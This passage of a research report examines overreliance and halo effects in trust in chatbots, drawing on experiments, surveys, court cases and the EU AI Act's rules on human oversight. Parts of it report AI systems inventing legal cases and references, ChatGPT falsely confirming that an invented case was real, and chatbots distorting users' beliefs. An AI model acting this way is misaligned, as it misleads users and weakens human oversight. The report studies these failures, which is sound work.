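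The judges were 556 people and 13 models. Some saw no author labels, some saw the correct labels, and others saw the labels swapped, so that GPT-4's version appeared to be by Queneau. The table shows how often each group chose the version that GPT-4 had written.

| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

People chose GPT-4's version 13.7 percentage points more often when they thought Queneau had written it than when they knew GPT-4 had. For the models, the difference was 34.3 points, about two and a half times as large. Without labels, the models chose the two versions about equally often, and people chose GPT-4's slightly more often than Queneau's.

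The judges could read both passages in full, so this looks like the strong form of the halo effect, here favouring human authors. The nurse in the experiment on health advice had a similar advantage over two AI sources, but a nursing licence is some evidence of accuracy, whereas a passage has the same words whoever wrote it.

Because Queneau invented the exercises, a judge who was unsure what a style required might reasonably have treated the version labeled with his name as the standard. To test this, Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with plainer labels, such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and found a bias of similar size. But they used only models as judges in this test, so the famous name may explain part of the effect in people.

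In a second study, 14 models judged passages written by all 14, and the label changed their choices by 25.8 points on average, so the bias was not specific to GPT-4's writing. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learned the prejudice from human writing and from the preferences used in their training. If so, training on ratings has made a human bias stronger. But the study did not compare the same models before and after that training, so it can't show where the bias came from.

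### Replacing human raters with models

Replacing human raters with models appears to change the bias without removing it. The models in Malberg and colleagues' tests raised or lowered their ratings after irrelevant remarks, and models in the authorship experiment reacted to labels more strongly than people did. But only the authorship experiment directly compared models with people, and it was about literary style, so these results don't show that models are more easily swayed than people by confidence or friendliness when judging facts.

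A model's biases may also be harder to average out. If 100 people rate an answer and their errors are unrelated, the error in the average rating is typically a tenth of one person's error. Asking the same model 100 times reduces only the part of its error that varies between attempts, and leaves a fixed preference for human authors unchanged. People also share some biases, such as the crowdworkers' trust in assertive text, and adding more human raters would not remove those.

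One practical advantage of using models as judges is that researchers can easily test the same judge under different conditions. They can show it two answers in both orders, as Naveed and Fain did in some of their tests, or remove the author's name, and see whether its choice changes. People might remember the first round and try to be consistent. Tone is harder to isolate than order or names, because removing confidence from an answer can also change what it claims. For example, a doctor would not treat "this may be a rash" and "this is a rash" as the same diagnosis.

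## Surveys, records of use and documented failures

Surveys, records of conversations and known cases of harm can show how people rely on chatbots outside experiments, but each is incomplete. Survey respondents can't report errors they never noticed, a company's records cover only what happens within its own product, and known cases include only the failures that someone discovered.

### Stated trust

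About half of American adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026). Surveys disagree about how much users trust the health information AI gives them. *Use of AI For Health Information and Advice* (2026), a poll by the American health research organisation KFF, found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to give reliable health information. In a Gallup poll described by PBS, only about a third of recent users trusted the accuracy of such information, while 34% distrusted it and 33% did neither. Gallup's neutral option probably explains part of the gap, and people with some doubts may still choose "a fair amount".

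KFF found that only 18% of people who had not used AI for physical health trusted it. De Duro and colleagues also found lower trust among people who had never used an LLM. Good experiences may have raised users' trust, or people who distrusted chatbots may have stayed away. Pew Research Center's *Why Don’t Some People Use Chatbots?* (2026) provides some evidence for the second explanation, as 76% of non-users gave distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a reason for not using them.

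Users don't seem to assume that a clear answer is correct. In *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate the health information they got from different sources. The table shows the share of each source's users who gave it one of the top two ratings. The figure for chatbots' accuracy comes from a report on the same survey in Healthcare Dive, a trade publication.

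| Source | Extremely or very easy to understand | Extremely or very accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Health care providers | 55% | 65% |
| Major health websites | 42% | 48% |
| AI chatbots | 41% | 18% |

People rated chatbots and health websites almost equally easy to read, but were far less likely to call chatbots highly accurate. If ease of reading largely determined judgements of accuracy, the two accuracy ratings should have been closer. Ease of reading may still have had a smaller halo effect, because users might have rated chatbots' accuracy even lower if the answers had been hard to read. Different people rated the two sources, so part of the gap in accuracy ratings may come from differences between their users.

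Only 23% of respondents said it was highly important that the people who give them health information are likeable, while 75% said the same of relevant medical training. These answers are weak evidence of whether friendliness influences them, since people may not notice that influence. Most of the students who watched the Belgian instructor denied that liking him had affected their ratings.

### Students and invented references

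Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, asked 115 students at the University of Edinburgh how much they trusted ChatGPT overall and for each of 11 tasks. The students trusted it least for finding sources, with an average rating of 2.19 out of 5, compared with 3.05 for summarising. But trust in it for finding sources correlated most strongly with overall trust, at .31. Bouyzourn and Birch take this as a sign of automation bias, and suggest that students may confuse confident output with accurate output.

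The survey can't support that reading, because it didn't record whether anyone followed a wrong answer, and the students were, on average, rightly wary of the references. The correlation shows only that students who were less wary of them tended to trust ChatGPT more in general. With 115 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about .14 and .47, so the task involving sources may not be the one most closely related to overall trust.

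Ishaan, a postgraduate and one of the four students interviewed, gave a simpler explanation. He had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, but then looked up its references and found that some did not exist. He stopped trusting it for complex questions but still used it for grammar and summaries. Extending his distrust from references to complex questions seems largely warranted, since a system that invents a source may also invent a fact. A horn effect would more likely have put him off the grammar corrections as well.

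The other correlations are evidence against a strong general halo. If students had applied one opinion of ChatGPT to everything it did, their overall trust should have correlated clearly with their trust in it for every task. The correlation was .09 for coding and −.04 for summarising. Answers to single questions are noisy, which weakens correlations, but overall trust still correlated .55 with students' ratings of ChatGPT's expertise. Overall trust correlated only .14 with how human ChatGPT seemed, which could be due to chance.

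### Reported checking

In a survey by the security company F-Secure (2026), 89.5% said that checking a chatbot's answers was fully or mostly their own responsibility, but only 29.9% said they checked regularly, and 35.5% said they did so rarely or never. A press release on another survey, published as National Law Review's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI*, reports that 17.4% of AI users always verify what it tells them and about 12% rarely or never do, which is about a third of F-Secure's figure. Both surveys are weak evidence because companies often use such surveys for publicity and people may exaggerate how careful they are.

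F-Secure attributes the gap between belief and behaviour to automation bias. That may be part of the explanation, but a person can believe that checking is her responsibility and reasonably decide that a recipe or a film recommendation isn't worth checking. Separating the two explanations would have required survey questions about answers where a mistake would matter.

Survey questions about clicking links are a little more concrete. In Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of people who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked the links, and another 37% said they sometimes did. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) cites a British study for a publishers' association in which one in four ChatGPT users said they clicked through. Publishers have an interest in the result because they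 lose visitors when people don't click, but Kim and colleagues' participants also left most sources unopened.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports under the heading "Almost nobody clicks through" that only 4% of people in the Reuters Institute's survey of 27 markets always or often go from chatbots to original sources. That 4% is a share of all respondents, including those who never use chatbots for news. If one respondent in ten used chatbots for news, 40% of those users would always or often click through. Chatbot users who did click through were more likely than users of search engines or social media to be verifying a fact or checking the source.

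Some checks also protect users less than they seem to. According to the press release, 72% of AI users turn to Google when they want to verify an answer. Google often puts an AI summary above its results, and a user who stops there has compared one LLM's answer with another's. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten American adults read such summaries.

Other people use chatbots to check information from other sources. In Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), 8% of adults said they used chatbots for information about that year's midterm elections, and 71% of that group used them to check the accuracy of things they had heard or read elsewhere.

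Of the people who had asked AI about their physical health, 58% told KFF that they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Young adults did so less often. Among all adults aged 18 to 29, 36% had asked AI about their physical health and 21% had done so without following up, so more than half of those who asked did not follow up. But 38% of young people who had used AI for health said a major reason they used it was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. They may have relied on the chatbot without trusting it much, like the student whose pharmacy was closed.

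### Why cautious people still accept wrong answers

In the puzzle experiments, people followed most of the wrong advice they received. This is compatible with the doubts people express in surveys. For example, 74% of British adults told the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that they were concerned AI might produce inaccurate information.

General doubt about a chatbot, like a general disclaimer, doesn't help a user tell which answers are wrong. Suppose a woman thinks a chatbot gets 80 of every 100 health questions right, and that she would get 50 right alone. If she can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, she does best to accept all 100, so she could truthfully describe herself as cautious and still follow all 20 errors. If she instead replaced 20 answers at random with her own, she would discard about 16 correct answers to avoid four wrong ones, and her score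 would fall from 80 to about 74.

Other people may doubt chatbots in general but trust themselves to notice an error. KFF's *Use of Social Media and AI For Health Information and Advice* (2026) found that 56% of American adults were confident that they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true or false. The share was 69% among those who used AI for health at least monthly and 51% among those who used it less or not at all. The poll didn't test this ability, so the regular users may have become better at spotting errors with practice, or they may just have noticed few errors.

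KFF suggests that this confidence may explain why few people validate what they read. However, it asked only social media users how often they checked what they read, and 36% said they did so with a health professional at least most of the time. People may check a chatbot's answers more or less often than a stranger's post.

### Records of conversations

Companies that run chatbots can observe some of what users do, without relying on users' memories. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from one week in January 2026. Anthropic used another copy of Claude to search each conversation for 11 user behaviours, such as checking a fact or questioning Claude's reasoning.

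In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an *artifact*, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Users gave more instructions in these conversations but examined the results less.

| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarified their goal | +14.7 points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 points |
| Built on earlier replies to refine the work | +9.7 points |
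| Asked Claude to explain its reasoning | −3.1 points |
| Checked facts | −3.7 points |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 points |

Users may have scrutinised the work less because it looked finished, which would be a halo effect in the broad sense. In general, people who refined their work were also much more likely to question it, perhaps because longer conversations offer more chances to do both. Artifact conversations involved more refinement but less questioning, so a lack of opportunity is unlikely to explain the drop in questioning.

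Anthropic offers two explanations other than the halo effect, and it can't rule out either with its data. Accuracy may matter less for some artifacts, such as the design of a web page. Users may also have tested the code or shown the document to a colleague, neither of which would appear in a record of the conversation. Running a program checks it more thoroughly than asking Claude whether it works. Anthropic could test the halo explanation by planting errors in a text, showing it to users at random as either a plain reply or a formatted document, and comparing how many errors each group reports.

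Anthropic analysed only conversations with several exchanges, so the sample also excludes the simplest kind of overreliance, in which a student asks for a dose, reads the answer and leaves. The company has an interest in the result too, because it was measuring its own product, although this result is not especially flattering. Outsiders would need access to the conversations to check how accurately Claude classified them.

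Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might distort users' views of reality, replace their values or lead them to act against those values. Anthropic estimates that severe cases occur in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the type of case. These figures measure risk rather than actual harm, because researchers can rarely tell from a conversation what the user did next.

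Users rated the riskier conversations more favourably than average. According to The Decoder, approval fell below average where there were signs that users had acted on the chatbot's value judgements or its advice about what to do, and some of these users expressed regret. Approval stayed high among users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them.

A halo could contribute to that last result, but it isn't needed to explain it. People who regret sending an angry message know that something went wrong. Someone who holds a false belief thinks she has learned something true, so her high rating is sincere and reasonable given what she believes. Developers who rely on users' ratings to find errors will therefore tend to miss errors that users believed.

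### Misjudged benefit

People can also misjudge how much AI helps them, even after hours of use. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers. They worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results that year. The table converts them into times for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

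| Estimate | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast before the trial | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

The programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. A halo effect could be responsible if AI made the work feel easier and they took ease as a sign of speed. But their estimate was close to their earlier forecast, so they may have learned little from experience, much as Biswas and colleagues' participants changed their minds too slowly. It is also hard to judge how long a task would have taken without AI. The trial doesn't separate these explanations, and it didn't measure how often the programmers accepted wrong code, only how long they worked.

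The slowdown may be out of date. In February 2026, METR reported early results from a second experiment with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR considered the data unreliable because many programmers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, which probably hid some of the benefit. If the 18% is right, better tools would have made a belief that AI saves a fifth of one's time nearly correct, without programmers becoming any better at judging the tools.

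### Court filings, a refunded report and a poisoning

The best-documented examples of overreliance come from lawyers, because judges and opponents look up the decisions that a filing cites. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer who did the research had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and its answer was yes. The judge penalised the lawyers partly because they stood by the cases after others had questioned whether the cases existed. He did not object to the use of AI as such.

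The lawyer testified that he had thought of ChatGPT as a kind of search engine and had not realised that it could make up cases. Someone used to legal databases, which return only real documents, could easily make that assumption. He misunderstood how the tool worked, and nothing in his account suggests that a good impression of some other quality of ChatGPT misled him.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI, which had passed 500 entries by the end of 2025. Many involved people representing themselves. The number can't be turned into a rate, because no one knows how many filings used AI, how many lawyers found and removed false citations, or how many false citations courts missed. Checking every citation in a random sample of filings would give a better estimate of how often invented cases reach a court.

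In October 2025, the Australian branch of the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about 440,000 Australian dollars for a government report on welfare rules. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte then issued a corrected version, which disclosed that its staff had used an LLM. The original had not mentioned AI, so if a halo effect discouraged officials from checking the references, it would have come from Deloitte's reputation rather than the LLM's, though there is no direct evidence of such an effect.

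The medical case most closely resembles the example of the student's drug dose. Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025) describe a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet after reading about the harms of table salt. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced the salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed *bromism*, or bromide poisoning, which can cause paranoia and hallucinations, and spent three weeks in hospital.

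The man's doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the man may have misapplied a partly correct answer. He had also decided to give up chloride before he consulted the chatbot, so confirmation bias may have played a part. Without the conversation, it is unclear whether ChatGPT told him to eat bromide and why he believed it was safe.

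## Trials of ways to reduce overreliance

People who distrust a chatbot more will accept fewer of its wrong answers, but they may also reject more of its right ones. A remedy is more useful if it helps them tell the two apart. In the invented figures below, two remedies each cut acceptance of wrong answers from 60% to 40%.

| Remedy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Misjudged answers per 100, chatbot right 50% of the time | Misjudged answers per 100, chatbot right 90% of the time |
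|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | 40 | 24 |
| General distrust | 60% | 40% | 40 | 40 |
| Better discrimination | 80% | 40% | 30 | 22 |

Researchers often test remedies for overreliance with a chatbot that is right half the time, which makes general distrust seem harmless. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, the same distrust adds 16 mistakes per 100 answers.

### Doubt expressed in the answer

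A chatbot can warn people about a particular answer by expressing doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this with 404 people in the United States, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Three groups also saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, half of which were wrong. Half the answers shown to one of these groups began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and half of those shown to another began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

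| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 2.13 |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 2.03 |
| AI, first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.10 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 1.57 |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it significantly less and were significantly more accurate than when it expressed no doubt. Impersonal doubt had no significant effect on either measure. But the two wordings did not differ significantly on either measure, so this is only modest evidence that the first person works better. People without the AI were the fastest and most accurate, which is less surprising given that the AI was wrong half the time.

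The researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the doubt was unrelated to whether an answer was correct. It seems to have helped by prompting people to check the answers. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the internet for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that did not. The next table shows how often people answered correctly when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

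| Answer shown | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No doubt, from an AI that never expressed any | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| No doubt, from an AI that sometimes expressed impersonal doubt | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal doubt | 83.1% | 48.0% |
| No doubt, from an AI that sometimes expressed first-person doubt | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person doubt | 89.2% | 52.0% |

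Impersonal doubt affected only the answers that contained it. First-person doubt may have made people warier of the whole system, because they also rejected more of the wrong answers that expressed no doubt. They were less willing to use the system again, at 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25 for the group that saw no doubt. Kim and colleagues had not planned to compare right and wrong answers, so these patterns need further testing.

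Either wording could make people less accurate if a usually accurate chatbot used it at random. If the figures in the table held for a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, people would get about two fewer answers right in every 100 when it expressed first-person doubt, and about nine fewer when it expressed impersonal doubt. Doubt is more useful when it appears mainly in wrong answers, but Kim and colleagues cite earlier work showing that how confident or doubtful an LLM sounds is a poor guide to its accuracy.

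People can also check an answer by opening its citation. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park gave six people quiz answers with citations that either supported the answer or were clearly irrelevant. Participants opened 70% of the citations when the answer began "I'm not sure" and 30% when it did not. They accepted 58% of answers after opening a relevant citation and 16% after opening an irrelevant one.

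The researchers suggest that doubt protects people mainly when the citation is irrelevant. It lowered acceptance of those answers by 10 percentage points, compared with 6.7 points for answers with a relevant citation. With 60 answers in each condition, the difference is two answers. The published averages are also hard to reconcile, because together they imply that participants accepted about 99% of answers whose irrelevant citation they had not opened, but only 62% of those whose relevant citation they had not opened. Half of all the answers were correct, so rejecting one with an irrelevant citation could mean rejecting a correct answer. This trial is too small to support the researchers' idea, but a larger one would be worthwhile.

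### Colour-coded confidence

A search tool can mark the parts of an answer that are most likely to be wrong. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) first measured how much people relied on a tool without such marks. They asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space with length, using either ordinary search or a tool based on GPT-3.5.

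People with the LLM tool took about 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 for those with ordinary search, and were just as accurate on the first four pairs. The fifth pair included a Toyota 4Runner. The LLM tended to give the car's cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task called for the space with the seats folded down. Only 47% of people with the LLM tool chose the right car, compared with 93% of those with ordinary search. The two groups still rated their tools about equally reliable.

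In a second experiment, 120 people used a tool based on GPT-3. For some, the tool coloured a number red if the model had given that number a probability of 50% or less when writing it. For others, it also coloured the remaining numbers green. The table shows the results for a pair of cars for which the model's first reply was likely to be wrong.

| Display | Chose the right car | Average number of queries |
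|---|---|---|
| No colours | 26% | 2.2 |
| Red only | 53% | 3.0 |
| Red and green | 58% | 3.6 |

The colours made people check more and choose better when the model was wrong, without making them less accurate on two easier pairs. People got better at telling when to rely on the model, rather than trusting it less in general. The colours also slowed people down, and the version with both colours did so even on the easier pairs. Ratings of the tool's reliability did not change significantly.

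The experiment tested the colours under favourable conditions, though. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the difficult pair. Wrong numbers were therefore likely to be red, and anyone who asked again could get the right ones. An ordinary chatbot may assign a high probability to a wrong number, or repeat it when asked again. Spatharioti and colleagues also note that a model's probabilities may not match its accuracy, and that training on human preferences can make the match worse.

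Highlighting helped people less in the trial reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). In it, 400 people answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some saw plain advice, while others saw advice with a disclaimer, advice with uncertain words highlighted, or hints that did not state the answer.

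Of the three remedies, highlighting had the least effect on reliance, and it worsened people's opinion of the advice. One likely reason is that people could do little about a highlighted word. Someone who sees a doubtful figure for cargo space can look it up, but seeing a doubtful word in a logical argument doesn't help her find the right answer.

The remedies tended to reduce reliance on good advice as well as bad, as does the general distrust described in the first table. The disclaimer was the exception, making reliance more appropriate on the logic questions but not on the jar task. People also judged their own choices poorly. In some conditions, their confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they had chosen well.

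### Explanations and the cost of checking

An explanation can help people catch a wrong answer if it makes the answer easier to check. Suppose a task takes ten minutes to do alone, a chatbot gets it wrong 20% of the time, and an undetected error takes 30 minutes to fix. Someone who accepts every answer spends an average of six minutes per task fixing errors (20% of 30).

If checking the explanation takes eight minutes and always reveals any error, the user spends an average of ten minutes, because she also has to redo the ten-minute task 20% of the time. If checking takes two minutes, the average is four. A sensible user would check the second explanation but not the first, although both checks are quicker than doing the task herself. If a check took as long as the task, the average would be 12 minutes, which is longer than doing the task alone.

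A completed sudoku is easy to check because the rules show whether it is right. But to check a chatbot's explanation of a drug dose, a student would have to look up the dose, which would have answered her question without the chatbot. For this reason, Bo and colleagues argue that remedies for overreliance should help people verify advice, which doesn't always require showing them how the system works.

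The effort of checking may explain why sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers in the earlier experiment with the fictitious LLM Theta, while explanations increased it. The colours on the car measurements also made checking easier. Each choice depended on four numbers, and red showed people which to check first.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, offer another reason why explanations often fail. They argue that people rarely assess each explanation and instead form a general opinion of how competent the AI is, and they cite evidence that the mere presence of explanations can improve that opinion. If so, explanations can create a halo effect in the broad sense, because an answer that comes with reasons seems more accurate whether or not the reasons are good. The calculation above suggests that people may be less biased than this, and skip the reasons because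 reading them isn't worth the time. If time is what stops people, making the reasons quicker to check should reduce overreliance, but it would do less for someone who is satisfied just to see that reasons exist.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a task so that people have to stop and think before they decide. Hospitals do this with checklists and diagnostic time-outs. According to Buçinca and colleagues, studies in medicine suggest that these measures improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias does.

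Before the release of ChatGPT, Buçinca and colleagues tested the approach with 199 people and a simulated AI. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. Some had no AI, and some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The rest had one of three forcing designs: they chose before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

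The forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion at once, but people still followed some wrong suggestions on meals where they would have done better alone. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On average, the designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. Many of the people such a feature is meant to protect might switch it off if they could.

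Deciding first should reduce anchoring, because people form an estimate before they see the AI's number. A student who had guessed 400 milligrams would notice that the chatbot's dose was twice as high. She might still trust the chatbot over her own guess because it had edited her essay well, so deciding first does not remove the halo effect. It also helps less when someone has no idea what the dose should be.

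Trials with LLMs show that people can still rely too much on advice after committing to an answer. The 46 doctors in an earlier experiment answered before they saw an LLM's advice but still gave up some correct answers when the advice was wrong. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' trial also answered first. Neither trial had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so we can't tell from them how much answering first helped.

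Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also asked participants to answer before showing them the advice, which may have made them more careful. Someone who takes a question straight to a chatbot may rely on it more than these experiments suggest.

The hints in Bo and colleagues' trial are another form of cognitive forcing, because people had to work out what answer the advice supported. On both the logic questions and the jars, those who received hints more often kept their own answer when it was the better one. They also took significantly longer. The extra time may be acceptable to a student practising for an exam, but a patient with an urgent question about a medicine needs a clear answer.

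### Warnings and corrections

General disclaimers on chatbots had weak and mixed effects in the earlier experiments, but a short warning helped in one trial. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people true and deliberately false answers that GPT-3.5 had written to everyday questions. When the question was what colour the sun looks from space, for example, the true answer was white, a slightly false one was pale violet and a wildly false one was neon green. For half the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information. The table shows how accurate people thought the answers were, on a scale from 1 to 5.

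| Answer | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Slightly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Wildly false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning made false answers less believable without significantly affecting belief in true ones, so people became better at telling them apart. It appeared beside every answer, so it could not have shown which ones were wrong. It more likely prompted people to use what they already knew. The effect was small, and on average people still rated answers that were slightly false above the middle of the scale. The warning also did not significantly change how often they liked or shared false answers.

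*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) found that people can lose trust in AI and still be influenced by what it writes. The first experiment had 603 participants in the United States. Most read a misleading article, written with ChatGPT, in favour of *trickle-down economics*, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. A control group read an unrelated article. Everyone then rated statements about the theory and about their trust in AI.

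Some participants saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." It had no significant effect on their trust in AI or on how far the article influenced them. Others first read a 174-word warning that AI can repeat human biases and make false claims. Warning people that a source is unreliable before they see its message is called *source discrediting*. The warning lowered participants' general trust in AI, but the article influenced them about as much as it influenced people who had read no warning.

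Spearing and colleagues suggest that the warned participants didn't know enough about economics to find the flaws in the article. Prior knowledge could also explain why Nahar and colleagues' much shorter warning worked, since many people know enough to doubt that the sun is neon green.

A second experiment, with 620 people, somewhat supports this explanation. It used a new article containing invented experts and statistics, and a longer, 301-word warning. After the article, some participants also read a 77-word correction, which said fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading and gave the main criticisms of the theory.

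| Remedy | Lowered trust in AI | Reduced the article's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before the article | Yes | Not significantly |
| Correction after the article | Not significantly | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes, to about the level of people who never read it |

The correction and the warning did not differ significantly in how much they reduced the article's influence, so the correction may not have worked better. A correction also requires someone to know that the text is wrong, which is rarely possible while a user is reading a chatbot's reply. Because every AI article about the theory was misleading, the experiments can't show whether the warning would have made people reject accurate information too.

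The lower trust in AI may have mattered so little because people were not relying much on who wrote the article. In both experiments, the article was about as persuasive when it was attributed to a human as when it was attributed to ChatGPT. People can find an argument convincing without having a good opinion of its source, so correcting a halo around the source would not necessarily change their minds.

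### Remedies aimed at the halo effect

A remedy can reduce overreliance without reducing the halo effect. Suppose people accept 50% of a friendly chatbot's wrong answers and 40% of a neutral one's. If a warning lowers these figures to 40% and 30%, people reject more errors, but friendliness still adds 10 percentage points. If a remedy instead changes them to 42% and 40%, it removes most of the halo effect, although people still accept many wrong answers. None of the trials of remedies described above compared a friendly chatbot with a neutral one or tested whether success at one task raised trust in another, so their results can't show whether the remedies reduced the halo effect or only overreliance in general.

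The most direct approach is to have people rate accuracy separately from qualities such as friendliness. Asking one person for separate scores is probably not enough, because Thorndike's army officers and the crowdworkers who checked AI-written texts both gave separate ratings and still showed signs of a halo or horn effect. Links between essay scores weakened when a different person marked each trait. A company that pays people to rate its chatbot could divide the ratings in the same way, but someone using a chatbot alone could not.

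Hiding style is more practical, since a chatbot could give its answers in plain, neutral prose. The earlier experiments on warmth tested this indirectly with LLM users. In the search experiment, people seemed to accept fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones from the neutral chatbot, so removing the warmth would have made little difference to how well they told right answers from wrong ones. In the experiment on flood risk, the neutral assistant was more persuasive than the warm one, so hiding warmth could increase a chatbot's influence.

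Removing the halo effect may lead to more mistakes if, without it, people would be too sceptical of an accurate chatbot. Neutral prose is safer when people trust the chatbot too much.

The obvious remedy for a halo between skills is to show users how accurate the chatbot is at each task. If the student knew that the chatbot was right about 95% of grammar questions but only 60% of questions about doses, its good work on her essay would give her less reason to trust the dose. Biswas and colleagues' experiment came close to testing this. Participants saw the correct answer after every round of each task, but they were slow to change their estimates of the assistant's accuracy.

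A published accuracy score might work better, because people would not have to calculate it from ten separate results. To test this, researchers could have all participants watch a chatbot edit an essay well, then show half of them its score on medical questions before everyone asks it about doses. Repeating the comparison with people who had not seen the editing would show whether the score reduced the halo or just lowered trust in the chatbot's medical answers. The student still could not tell from a score of 60% whether 800 milligrams was one of the errors, so she would need to check the leaflet.

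## Human oversight in law and in practice

Someone who uses a chatbot at home can decide how carefully to check its answers. But when a company or public body uses AI to help decide who gets a job or a loan, the applicant depends on someone else to check its output. Several laws therefore provide for human oversight, in which a person monitors the system and can reject its output. How much this protects the applicant depends on how often overseers reject wrong output and how often they reject correct output.

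### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including systems used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. An LLM sold for ranking job applicants could fall into this class, but a general chatbot that tells a student how much medicine to take usually would not.

Article 14 places the main duty on the *provider*, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, reject that output and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying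 or over-relying" on it, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

This requirement is modest, because a provider can meet it without showing that overseers resist automation bias or catch errors. Awareness may not help much either, because an overseer can know about automation bias and still not notice it in a particular case. The medical students in the prescribing experiment knew that the software's alerts were sometimes wrong, and many still followed the wrong ones.

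Article 14 doesn't mention the halo effect. The duty to help overseers understand a system's abilities and limits comes closest to addressing it, because overseers could then learn, for example, that a hiring tool reads certificates accurately but judges written answers badly.

The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, has a separate duty to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and to give them the support they need, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Neither article requires anyone to measure how well the overseers perform.

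In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise this division of duties as uneven. They argue that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the awareness duty will be hard to enforce. For example, a provider can describe automation bias in a manual, but it doesn't decide how many applications an employee reviews in a day. A regulator would also struggle to prove that an overseer was unaware of the bias at a particular time, although it can easily check whether the manual describes it.

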